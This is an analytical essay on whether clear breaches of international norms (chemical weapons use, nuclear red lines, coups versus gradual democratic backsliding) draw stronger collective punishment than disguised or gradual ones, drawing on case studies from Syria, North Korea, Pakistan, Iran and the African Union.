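Most people say they oppose chemical weapons, but some may say so only because it is the respectable answer. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tried to measure this in the United States with three list experiments, a method that doesn't require anyone to admit to a sensitive view. Each person in one randomly chosen group sees several statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group does the same with the sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agreed with 1.50 statements on average and the second with 1.75, that would mean about 25% of the second group agreed with the added statement.

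The researchers compared such estimates with people's direct answers and found that between 10% and 17% of Americans concealed their support for using chemical weapons. In a summary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they put concealed support at about 15% and open support at about 10%, so roughly a quarter of the public would accept using chemical weapons in war. One weakness of the method is that it estimates support only for the group, not for any individual. It also assumes that adding the sensitive item does not change how people answer the others.

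Enforcement might depend less than it seems on whether opposition to chemical weapons is sincere. In the model of joint punishment, a state imposes sanctions because it expects others to, whether or not it cares about gas. People who hide their views for fear of disapproval also show that the norm still has some force. But such support could vanish quickly once people discover how many others share their private opinion. Blair and colleagues think a shock like the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have this effect.

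Another experiment separated the type of weapon from the harm it does. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) had 1,046 American adults each evaluate twenty possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, shown in pairs. Each strike had a randomly assigned weapon, chance of success and level of casualties ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Casualties had the largest influence on support. But when casualties and effectiveness were equal, people preferred cyberattacks and conventional weapons, followed by cluster munitions, then chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons.

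This usefully corrects the experiments by Yoeli and colleagues, in which the number of deaths hardly mattered. People who compare several attacks side by side respond to both the harm and the category. Allison and colleagues also suggest, though they did not test it, that riot-control agents are unlikely to provoke much aversion because governments may legally use them on civilians.

Like most of the nuclear surveys, these studies asked people about their own country. The Pew poll after Ghouta suggests that many would not make sacrifices to punish another country.

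### The category or the interests of strong states?

The ban on gas may have made action possible by defining a breach that all governments could recognise, or powerful states may have acted when it suited them and used the ban as a justification. The record is consistent with either explanation.

In a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter asked why governments were so much readier to defend the chemical weapons ban than the more basic rule against killing civilians. She suggested that chemical weapons threaten the powerful because they are hard to control and give weak states and assassins a way to hurt stronger opponents. Strong states therefore have a selfish reason to enforce this ban, and less reason to enforce a rule that mainly protects the weak.

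Readers who replied to her gave explanations closer to the coordination theory. One pointed out that any use of gas is a breach, whereas killing civilians is a breach only if the attack on them was deliberate, so an accuser has to prove intent. Others said that nearly every military power has killed civilians, so any government that tried to punish Syria for it would have been accused of doing the same. The ban on gas is easier to enforce without hypocrisy because few states break it.

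Horschig and Tezcür argue that self-interest shapes how states respond to violations, and that the norm has a "hierarchy of victims" in which Westerners are the best protected. They contrast the quick response to the Salisbury attack with the lack of response in 2016, when Amnesty International accused Sudan of using chemical weapons in Darfur. In the 1960s the United States knew that Egypt was dropping gas bombs in Yemen but criticised it only quietly, partly because American forces were using herbicides in Vietnam.

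Some of their comparisons are less convincing than they first appear. The evidence on Darfur was weaker, as they partly concede, and Salisbury was also an attack by one state on another's territory. In October 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on six Russians and a research institute because Russian agents had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that year, which contradicts their claim that governments offered little but words. The response was still milder than the one to Salisbury, although the weapon was of the same type.

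Self-interest explains the American response to Halabja much better than the clarity of the ban does. Iraq was fighting Iran, which Washington regarded as the greater threat, and American officials would not have wanted to weaken Iraq however clear the ban was. By 2013 the Convention had strengthened the ban, which explains some of the contrast with the response to Syria, but Assad was also an adversary whom the West could bomb at little risk to itself.

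The strikes after the Douma attack are harder to explain by self-interest. The Western powers disliked Assad just as much in March 2018 as in April, and they could have cited plenty of other atrocities as a pretext. But they waited for a chemical attack, and then chose targets connected with chemical weapons instead of trying to change the course of the war. They had been willing to use force without a chemical attack in 2011, when NATO bombed Libya to protect civilians. Within Syria, though, the use of gas seems to have determined which of the government's crimes they would punish with missiles. Whether they would punish a government at all depended on which government it was, and Russia has faced much milder consequences for using gas in Ukraine.

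## Which nuclear thresholds drew a response, and which were passed step by step?

Russia and Syria differ in so many ways that we can learn little about how much a clear breach matters by comparing them. Nuclear proliferation allows a better comparison because a country that builds a bomb passes several possible limits over many years, while its friends and enemies often stay much the same. If clarity matters, other governments should react more strongly when the country passes the clearer limits.

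The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Members may still enrich uranium (raise the share of its most easily split isotope) for peaceful purposes, but the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out that governments have no accepted definition of a nuclear weapons programme. States that want to stop a particular country from acquiring nuclear weapons have therefore drawn their own red lines.

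### Four weaknesses of a red line

Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller compared these lines in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017). Building on Schelling, they asked how a country could get closer to a bomb without provoking punishment, and identified four weaknesses it might exploit. A line can be arbitrary, with little to distinguish it from nearby points, which leaves it open to salami tactics. It can be imprecise, so governments disagree about where it lies. Outsiders may be unable to verify whether anyone has crossed it. It can also be incomplete, blocking one route to a weapon but leaving another open.

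Most possible lines have at least one of these weaknesses.

| Red line | How a country can get around it |
|---|---|
| No enrichment plant | Hide a small plant, or make plutonium in a reactor instead |
| No enrichment above a set level | Go slightly over, or stockpile material just below |
| No weapons programme | Describe the research as civilian |
| No assembled weapon | Keep the parts separate until it needs them |
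| No nuclear test | Build weapons without testing them |

The line against a weapons programme is especially unclear. Altman and Miller mention two scholars' lists of past programmes that disagree about five countries. The first list classes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having only explored nuclear weapons and Yugoslavia as having pursued them, while the second does the reverse. Governments would have trouble making this distinction at the time if historians still cannot settle it decades later.

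A nuclear test is far easier to recognise than a suspicious enrichment plant, but by then the country has a bomb. Suppose, to use invented figures, that governments are 90% likely to punish a test, but punishment at that stage ends only 5% of programmes. They are only 20% likely to punish a suspicious enrichment plant, but punishment at that stage ends half of programmes. Drawing the line at a test would then end 4.5% of programmes, and drawing it at the plant would end 10%. A government might therefore prefer the earlier line even if it will often fail to enforce it.

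Altman and Miller also warn that when a country crosses a weak line, the weakness may not be the reason, because a determined government might have crossed a strong one too.

### North Korea before and after its first test

In 1994 North Korea, an NPT member, agreed with the United States to freeze its production of plutonium. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted it with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. They reported that the North Koreans had admitted this, but North Korea denied making any such admission. The United States and its partners stopped sending fuel oil under the 1994 agreement. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

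The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which met in April 2003 and expressed concern but imposed no measures. China opposed sanctions and hosted talks instead. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, describes the global effort to make future withdrawals less likely as "all but nonexistent".

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council, including China, voted unanimously to ban the sale to North Korea of heavy weapons, luxury goods and anything useful to its nuclear and missile programmes.

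The dispute over enrichment fits the theory well. The evidence was secret, North Korea denied the accusation, and by 2007 American officials had become less confident about how far the programme had gone. The withdrawal fits less well, because North Korea announced it publicly. However, the NPT allows a member to leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Governments could argue about whether North Korea had met the conditions, so the withdrawal was not clearly a violation, even though it was public.

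Other things had changed by 2006. In early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and had little attention for North Korea. North Korea declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and in July 2006 it ignored Chinese warnings and fired several ballistic missiles. The Council responded to the launches with a milder resolution. China may have been losing patience anyway. The sanctions also demanded little of China at first. Each country could decide what counted as a luxury, and China's trade with North Korea kept growing for years.

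### India's two sets of explosions

India never joined the NPT. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had experimented with peaceful explosions and the NPT itself provided for sharing their benefits. Critics of such projects had feared that a country would exploit this kind of exception, as India did.

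Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of the country's 1974 nuclear test. The United States protested mildly and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station. Countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting to agree on stricter rules, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This response lasted longer, though it did not punish India directly.

In May 1998 India tested again, and this time its prime minister declared it a nuclear weapon state. Pakistan tested later that month. The United States imposed economic and military sanctions on both countries, Japan froze new aid loans, and several rich countries agreed to delay non-humanitarian World Bank lending. The Security Council unanimously condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions, and Russia and France did not impose their own.

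India's 1998 tests are useful evidence because other governments had known for 24 years that India could make a nuclear explosion. The tests revealed some technical progress, but they changed those governments' estimates of the danger less than a first test would have. The biggest change was that India no longer claimed a peaceful purpose.

Congress had also changed the law in 1994, requiring the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the recognised five that tested a nuclear device, so President Clinton had little choice. The clarity of the threshold may still have contributed indirectly, since a test is a convenient trigger for an automatic penalty. But according to the Congressional Research Service (1999), Clinton began waiving sanctions in December 1998, and Congress then allowed waivers without a time limit. President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests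 in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### Pakistan's yearly certificate

Before 1998 Pakistan had crossed several American red lines without testing a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) recounts that President Carter suspended aid in 1979, after the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Later that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. American support for the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan, so in 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the rule on enrichment for five years. Aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

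In 1982 Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Pakistan risked losing US aid if it assembled a bomb, shared the technology or extracted plutonium outside international safeguards. In 1984 Zia said that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, roughly the level ordinary reactors need. Reagan replied in a letter that going higher "would have the same significance" as crossing the earlier lines.

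Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes the argument over that letter's wording. Kenneth Adelman, then head of the arms control agency Iklé had once led, wanted it to say explicitly that aid would end. He feared that vaguer words would lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began stockpiling weapons. The Pentagon preferred to warn of "the gravest impact", and the letter did not explicitly threaten to end aid.

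Pakistan enriched uranium above 5% anyway. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a memo by Adelman, concludes that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb and that Zia had lied about it. Adelman recommended halting military sales but admitted that the "least bad alternative" might be to accept the enrichment. In August 1987 an American envoy told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed it off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

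Congress had meanwhile tried to set a firmer limit with the Pressler amendment of 1985, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The administration had to decide what "does not possess" meant, even though the condition sounded absolute. Adelman wrote in his memo that officials had defined possession to include having all the parts and being able to assemble them quickly, and that he could see no convincing basis for another certificate under that definition. Reagan kept signing them, and Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, signed one more.

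In October 1990 Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped. Senator Pressler said in the Congressional Record (1995) that 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered five years later. Pakistan had probably moved closer to a finished weapon in 1990, during a crisis with India. But Washington also needed Pakistan less, because Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. American officials later said they had certified Pakistan in 1989 knowing it had probably crossed some of the lines, so the facts had been fairly clear for some time before the United States acted on them.

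Another law, the Solarz amendment, shows how a strict rule can fail when its only penalty is so drastic that the government prefers not to impose it. The amendment required the president to cut off aid to any government that illegally sought American materials for a nuclear bomb. In July 1987 American agents arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. Reagan continued the aid on national security grounds. Representative James Leach had said that the amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

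### Israel and the flash at sea

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although American officials had concluded by the end of the 1960s that it had them or could quickly build them. Israel said it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while Israel was trying to buy American fighter jets, Pentagon officials asked its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. Historians generally believe that President Nixon privately accepted something close to this the following year.

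Rabinowitz (2014), in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, describes informal deals of this sort with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Washington would ignore their programmes as long as they did not test, because a test by a Cold War partner would openly damage US policy and embarrass Washington. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, add that the United States first tried to stop all three countries, and concentrated on preventing further steps such as testing only after that failed.

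These deals gave both sides an interest in Israel not crossing the clear line against testing. Israel kept its aid, and the United States never had to choose between punishing a friend and visibly abandoning its policy. On this account, Washington took that line seriously enough to bargain over it, but the line did nothing to keep Israel from having the bomb.

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern. Suspicion fell on Israel, South Africa or both together. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Several American intelligence and research bodies disagreed. In February 1980 President Carter wrote in his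 diary of a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had tested a bomb.

The finding would have been very inconvenient for Carter. Under American law, countries that tested nuclear devices could already lose aid, Israel had signed a peace treaty with Egypt six months earlier, and he faced an election. These pressures don't prove that politics influenced the panel, because the physical evidence was incomplete and many of the panel's critics had interests of their own. Still, a government that must punish an established breach but doesn't want to has a reason to set a high standard of proof. A flat ban can strengthen that reason, because the government cannot argue that the breach was minor.

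### Iran's climb from 3.67% to 60%

Enrichment levels are not an even scale, though they look like one. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are the useful isotope, and a centrifuge plant removes the others. The sums below ignore the useful atoms lost along the way.

| Level | Atoms left for every 7 useful ones | Removed since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | – |
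| 3.67% | 191 | 809 |
| 20% | 35 | 156 |
| 60% | 12 | 23 |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 8 | 4 |

The enrichment work a plant has to do doesn't fall quite as steeply, but most of it is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%. The last step, from 60% to weapons-grade, is therefore physically the smallest, although governments have talked about it most.

The West began with a stricter line. After opponents of the Iranian government revealed a secret plant at Natanz in 2002, the Bush administration insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all. In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment. Iran refused. The Council imposed sanctions that December, and by 2010 it had tightened them three times, with Russia and China voting in favor.

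These sanctions suggest that states can respond together to something less obvious than a nuclear test. Iran had no bomb, and many governments accepted that the NPT allowed some enrichment. But the Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment in effect replaced a dispute about Iran's intentions with a flat ban, which Iran was openly breaking. Even so, the sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to nearly 20% in 2010.

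By 2012 the United States and Israel, the two governments most likely to use force, disagreed about which nuclear threshold Iran must not cross. Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama's position, that Iran must not have a weapon, with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's view assumed that enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb was essentially equivalent to a bomb. At the United Nations that September, he drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the point where Iran would have enough 20% enriched uranium to go on to make one weapon.

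Israel's numerical threshold was arbitrary, yet Iran seems to have stayed below it, partly by converting some of its uranium enriched to 20% into a form that was harder to enrich further. Iran may have had other reasons for doing so, and it never said it was respecting the threshold. But Israel made the threat alone, so it did not face the coordination problem that undermines numerical thresholds.

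A 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers capped uranium enrichment at 3.67% and Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, at 130 tonnes. Iran slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016, and nobody imposed a penalty. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then passed the 3.67% cap in July 2019, returned to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. It could present each step as a response to American sanctions or Israeli sabotage, and the remaining parties had some sympathy with its complaint about sanctions. The American withdrawal may explain their slow response as much as Iran's gradual steps do.

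The red lines for Iran's nuclear program moved as the program advanced. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) puts Iran, in late 2021, at probably a month or less from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Iran would need another year or two to make a bomb that a missile could deliver, but inspectors do not track that work. The American envoy said only that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran came "too close for comfort", which is a graded standard. According to Foreign Affairs (2024), Britain, France and Germany threatened in 2023 to restore United Nations sanctions if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade, and Iran threatened to leave the NPT.

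Weapons-grade enrichment was the easiest remaining line to recognise, and Iran stopped short of it while its stockpile grew. *Our Iran policy has failed*, from JINSA, a Washington group that favours a tougher policy, argues that Iran had so much material just under 90% that the remaining gap was "a distinction without a difference". By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

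The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that such shifting lines damage the credibility of whoever draws them. Lebovic (2016) thinks in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early policy on Iran focused too much on finding the right line. In his view, governments look to tangible indicators like these and neglect the other side's goals.

### The strikes and the returned sanctions

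On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined the attack. Iran had not tested a weapon, and no one has shown that it had assembled one or produced a stock of weapons-grade uranium. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, though members disputed that judgment. Israel also had an opportunity to attack because it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024.

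So the most violent response to any of these programmes came even though no clear line had been crossed. Israel had acted similarly when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It needed at most one partner each time, so it did not have to wait for a wider coalition to agree.

The United Nations sanctions returned by a different route. Under the 2015 deal, any remaining party could complain of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. This graded standard carried an automatic penalty, which worked where the Council's 2013 promise to punish Syria had failed. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result,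 and the three countries acted when they did more because the procedure would expire in October than because of any new step in Iran's enrichment.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. RFE/RL reported in November that large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but that the American naval blockade continued and Iran refused to send any enriched uranium abroad. The American demand had become vague again. In October Vice President Vance called for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, and Murphy (2026) writes in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that it was unclear exactly what he meant. Talks had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

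The strikes have also made it harder to check whether Iran has crossed any future line. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. The IAEA does not know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). If Iran enriched to 90% there, other governments might not find out.

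### Did governments respond to clarity or to danger?

The North Korean and Indian cases support a limited version of the theory. In both, a declared weapons test drew a quicker and broader response than earlier steps that the government could deny or explain. However, a test also reveals greater danger. After North Korea's test in October 2006, other governments could no longer doubt that it was able to build a bomb, and they had to plan accordingly. A government that cared only about the threat, and not about clear rules, would also have reacted more strongly to the test.

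India's 1998 tests come closest to separating the effect of crossing a clear threshold from the effect of the perceived danger, because they changed other countries' response more than their beliefs about the danger. Israel probably had a larger arsenal than India for decades and suffered no comparable penalty while it stayed silent about it, but unlike India, it was also a close American partner. Pakistan shows how much relations with the United States mattered, because the same evidence of enrichment that stopped its American aid in 1979 did not stop it in 1987.

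These cases also leave out some successes. Rabinowitz and Miller note that the United States went to great lengths to stop Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. All three depended on American protection, so Washington could enforce an early and rather unclear threshold without assembling a coalition. They never reached the later thresholds, so comparing only countries that did makes early thresholds look weaker than they are.

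Counting sanctions after a test can also understate the effect of a clear line against testing, because the line may have prevented other tests. In August 1977, Soviet satellites spotted apparent preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and both countries, along with France and others, pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa abandoned the site but later built six nuclear weapons in secret.

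## Are open breaches punished more often than gradual or disguised ones?

So few countries have tested nuclear weapons that it is hard to separate the effect of a test's clarity from that of other events at the time. Attacks on democracy are much more common. Many regional organisations expect their members to stay democratic. A member can break that rule suddenly, when soldiers arrest the president and announce on television that they have taken over, or gradually, when an elected president packs the courts, harasses the opposition and rewrites the constitution over several years. Both may leave the country equally undemocratic, but a coup happens on a particular day and every other government notices it. If clear breaches bring states together, coups should draw more punishment.

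They do, but it is harder to show that clarity is the reason.

### Who gets suspended?

The usual penalty is suspension, which takes away a member's vote and often its seat at meetings. In *The Punishment Phase*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) studied when organisations use it, collecting cases of political backsliding around the world from 1981 to 2007. The cases included coups and other abrupt changes of regime, flawed elections, worsening human rights abuses and political states of emergency. Counting each country separately in each year, they found 2,395 cases, of which fewer than 1% led to a suspension. Almost half of the cases involved human rights, and about as many involved states of emergency, so most of the unpunished breaches were things governments do gradually or can defend as necessary.

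The written rules explain little of this. Of the 229 charters that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read, only 18 both allowed suspension and mentioned democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Only five of the 18 organisations with such charters had suspended a member for backsliding, and so had some organisations with no such clause.

The researchers then tested which backsliders were most likely to be punished. Countries that fell further in a single year on a standard scale of democracy were more likely to be suspended, and weak countries were more likely to be suspended than powerful ones. Friends of the United States seemed somewhat safer, but that result was not statistically significant.

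Because the fall is measured year by year, a country that drops six points in one year counts as a worse offender than one that drops a point a year for six years, although both fall by the same total. The result therefore fits the idea that organisations respond to sudden breaches. But a sudden fall is also a severe one, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mainly argue that organisations save the penalty for serious offences because it has drawbacks. They add that a coup or a rigged election gives other states a definite moment to demand change, whereas a government's abuse of its citizens comes to seem normal after years.

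Governments and regional organisations can disagree even about how to respond to a coup. When the Egyptian army removed President Morsi in July 2013, the African Union suspended Egypt within two days, while many Arab leaders congratulated his successor. Such disagreements are common enough that Grundsfeld's *In the Eye of the Beholder* studies why regional organisations with overlapping membership treat the same country differently. It counts 96 suspensions by regional organisations between 1990 and 2022.

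### Flawed elections

Most elections have some irregularities, so other governments have to judge when these amount to fraud. In *Who Is Punished?*, Donno (2010) compiled data on how regional organisations responded to electoral misconduct in Latin America and the postcommunist countries. She writes that competing geopolitical interests among members can hinder enforcement, as can uncertainty about what the violation was and how far it went.

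Her statistical results support both. Organisations were less likely to act against countries of high geopolitical importance. They were more likely to act when international observers had watched the election, and the content of the observers' reports influenced which penalty the organisations chose.

Observers thus seem to do for elections what a trusted public ruling does in Hadfield and Weingast's model. They give every government the same account of what happened and make it awkward for a reluctant one to ignore it. This is encouraging for graded standards in general. However, observers do not visit a random sample of elections. An organisation that cares about a country may be more likely both to send observers and to punish fraud there, so some of the effect could come from the organisation's interest rather than the observers' information. Donno also compares flawed elections only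 with each other, so her study can't show how much less often they are punished than coups.

Governments that want to protect another government have reason to suppress such reports. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election crisis, the southern African regional bloc stopped publication of independent reports on the vote, according to IGCC's *Five questions on how dictators clubs are defending autocracy*. It then helped broker a deal that kept President Mugabe in office.

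### Fifty-five episodes in the Americas

*Regional organizations and the politics of sanctions against undemocratic behaviour* (Palestini, 2020) comes closest to directly comparing coups with slower breaches. It covers 55 presumed threats to democracy that came before regional organisations in the Americas between 1991 and 2018. The organisations imposed sanctions in eight cases, issued condemnations in eleven, and took no punitive action in the other 36.

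Palestini used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions under which an outcome reliably occurs. He considered whether the threat was against the government in office or came from it, how powerful the country was compared with its neighbours, and whether the United States supported action. No single condition explained sanctions, but they followed when someone threatened the government of a relatively weak state and the United States did not support a regional response. Organisations almost never imposed sanctions when the threat came from the government itself.

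The claim about the United States is surprising, and it rests on very few cases. In 2004 an American military plane flew President Aristide of Haiti into exile, and Washington backed the interim government that replaced him, but the Caribbean Community still suspended that government. Honduras fits the pattern only loosely, because the United States at first supported the country's suspension from the Organization of American States after the army deposed President Zelaya in 2009. It is safer to conclude that these organisations can sometimes act without American help.

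Venezuela was the only country that the organisations suspended for its own government's actions. The trade bloc Mercosur took no action for years while President Maduro became more authoritarian. In March 2017 the supreme court, which he controlled, took over the functions of the opposition-led parliament. Uruguay had resisted suspending Venezuela, but its foreign minister then conceded that "a rupture of the democratic order means a rupture of the democratic order". That July Maduro held an election for a new assembly, made up entirely of his supporters, with the power to rewrite the constitution. Mercosur suspended Venezuela six days later.

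Maduro had finally done something that even a sympathetic government could not explain away. But Argentina and Brazil, the bloc's largest members, had also replaced left-wing presidents friendly to him with right-wing ones who were not. States determined to punish can find a clear rule to enforce, and these new governments had not even waited for a clear breach of democracy. In September 2016 Mercosur gave Venezuela three months to adopt about 400 trade rules and 50 agreements, an impossible task for a country in such turmoil, and then suspended it for missing the deadline.

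### The African Union's record

The African Union (AU) has the strictest record against coups. Its predecessor avoided interfering in members' affairs, but the AU's founding treaty of 2000 bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from taking part in the union's activities. *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions*, from the South African research institute ISS, lists seven suspensions between June 2019 and August 2023.

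| Year | Countries the AU suspended |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Sudan (June) |
| 2020 | Mali (August) |
| 2021 | Guinea (September) and Sudan again (October) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January) |
| 2023 | Gabon and Niger (both in August) |

The list leaves out a second suspension of Mali in June 2021, after the same officers carried out another coup. The AU often acted quickly. It suspended Gabon the day after the army seized power, though it took almost four weeks to suspend Niger.

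Chad was the exception. President Idriss Déby died in April 2021 after being wounded while visiting troops at the front. Under the constitution, the head of the national assembly should have taken over, but a group of generals installed Déby's son instead. The AU did not suspend Chad, and ISS accuses the AU of using security risks as a pretext. Chad's army was important in the fight against jihadists across the region, so other governments had a strong reason to be lenient. They also had a slightly better excuse than usual, because the soldiers had not overthrown anyone.

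The AU has been much more tolerant of presidents who change the rules to stay in power. ISS criticises its silence over constitutional manipulation in Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, Guinea in 2020, and Gabon, Rwanda and the Central African Republic in 2023. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé pushed through a new constitution in 2020 that allowed him to run for a third term, and the AU did nothing. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, the AU suspended Guinea within five days.

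The organisations' rules were supposed to cover both kinds of breach. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The limits of regional democracy engineering* explains that the phrase "unconstitutional change of government" was meant to include politicians who manipulate elections as well as soldiers who seize power. But Hellquist and Palestini (2021), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, find that the AU has applied it mainly to military coups.

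The pattern has continued. The AU suspended Madagascar in October 2025 and Guinea-Bissau that November, in each case within two days of a coup. Guinea-Bissau's new rulers promised elections for 6 December 2026 but have since postponed them to 26 November 2028, three years after they took power. Bassene (2026), in *Crise politique en Guinée-Bissau*, reports that the head of the AU Commission denounced the delay and called for a rapid return to constitutional order. A coup is a clear breach, but how long a transition may reasonably last is a matter of degree. Military rulers can therefore prolong their rule one postponement at a time, as Mali's did when they put off the election planned for February 2024.

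### Did the suspensions deter later coups?

For a while it looked as though open breaches, such as coups, might be punished more often than gradual or disguised ones. According to Soumahoro (2023), in *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, Africa averaged 2.2 coups a year between 1960 and 1989, 1.6 in the 1990s and 0.8 from 2000 to 2019. The Africa Center's *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014* credits the decline to regional organisations that adopted and enforced clearly stated penalties.

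The timing supports this only in part, because coups had already become less frequent in the 1990s, before the AU existed. The end of the Cold War, when the superpowers lost interest in installing friendly officers, is another plausible cause. By 2023 the average had risen back to 1.8 a year, although the AU had kept the same rule and was enforcing it in nearly every case. Suspension may have deterred some officers who considered a coup, but it did not prevent second coups in Sudan, Mali or Burkina Faso, or later coups in Niger, Gabon, Madagascar or Guinea-Bissau.

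A country suspended from the African Union (AU) loses its vote but can still trade, and the AU's website marks the country's name with an asterisk. The suspension also tends to end once the country holds an election, even if the coup leader wins it. An AU charter bars the perpetrators of a coup from standing, but General Brice Oligui Nguema, who led the coup in Gabon, ran for president in April 2025 and won with more than 90% of the vote. The AU readmitted Gabon that same month, after a suspension of twenty months. An officer who wants to be president might well accept that penalty.

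West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, has tried harsher penalties. It closed borders and froze assets after several coups, and in 2023 it threatened to invade Niger but never did. Some of Mali's neighbours undermined the sanctions by working more closely with its military rulers, and the hardship turned many ordinary people against ECOWAS instead of the soldiers. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the bloc in January 2025.

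*In-Group We Trust, No More?* (Corda, 2026) examined all sanctions imposed on African countries between 1990 and 2021 to promote democracy. Those involving African organisations succeeded more often than those imposed by outside powers alone. Corda attributes this to the greater legitimacy of fellow members, but she also notes that they settle for less, accepting face-saving concessions that rarely make a country much more democratic.

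### A club of incumbents

Leaders' self-interest, rather than clarity, could also explain this pattern. Presidents and their ministers decide on suspensions, and coups threaten them personally. Tolerating a coup next door may encourage a president's own generals, but he may welcome the precedent set by a neighbour's third term. Palestini describes the democracy clauses as "biased by design" to protect incumbents.

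Some of his cases help separate the two explanations, because a coup differs from a slow takeover both in how visible it is and in whom it hurts.

| | Threat to the government in office | Threat from the government in office |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and open | Honduras 2009, military coup: suspended | Peru 1992 and Guatemala 1993, presidents seized parliament's powers: strong protests, no sanctions |
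| Gradual or in legal form | Paraguay 2012, impeachment: suspended. Brazil 2016, impeachment: no measures | Nicaragua 2008–2011, electoral fraud and attacks on the courts: statements of concern at most |

The clarity of a breach does not by itself explain how the organisations responded. If it did, they would have treated Peru like Honduras and spared Paraguay. Paraguay's congress removed President Lugo in about a day, but it used a procedure in the constitution, and lawyers could argue about whether it was fair. Lugo's fellow presidents still suspended the country. They may have had another motive, since Paraguay's senate had been blocking Venezuela's entry to Mercosur, and the other members admitted Venezuela while Paraguay could not vote.

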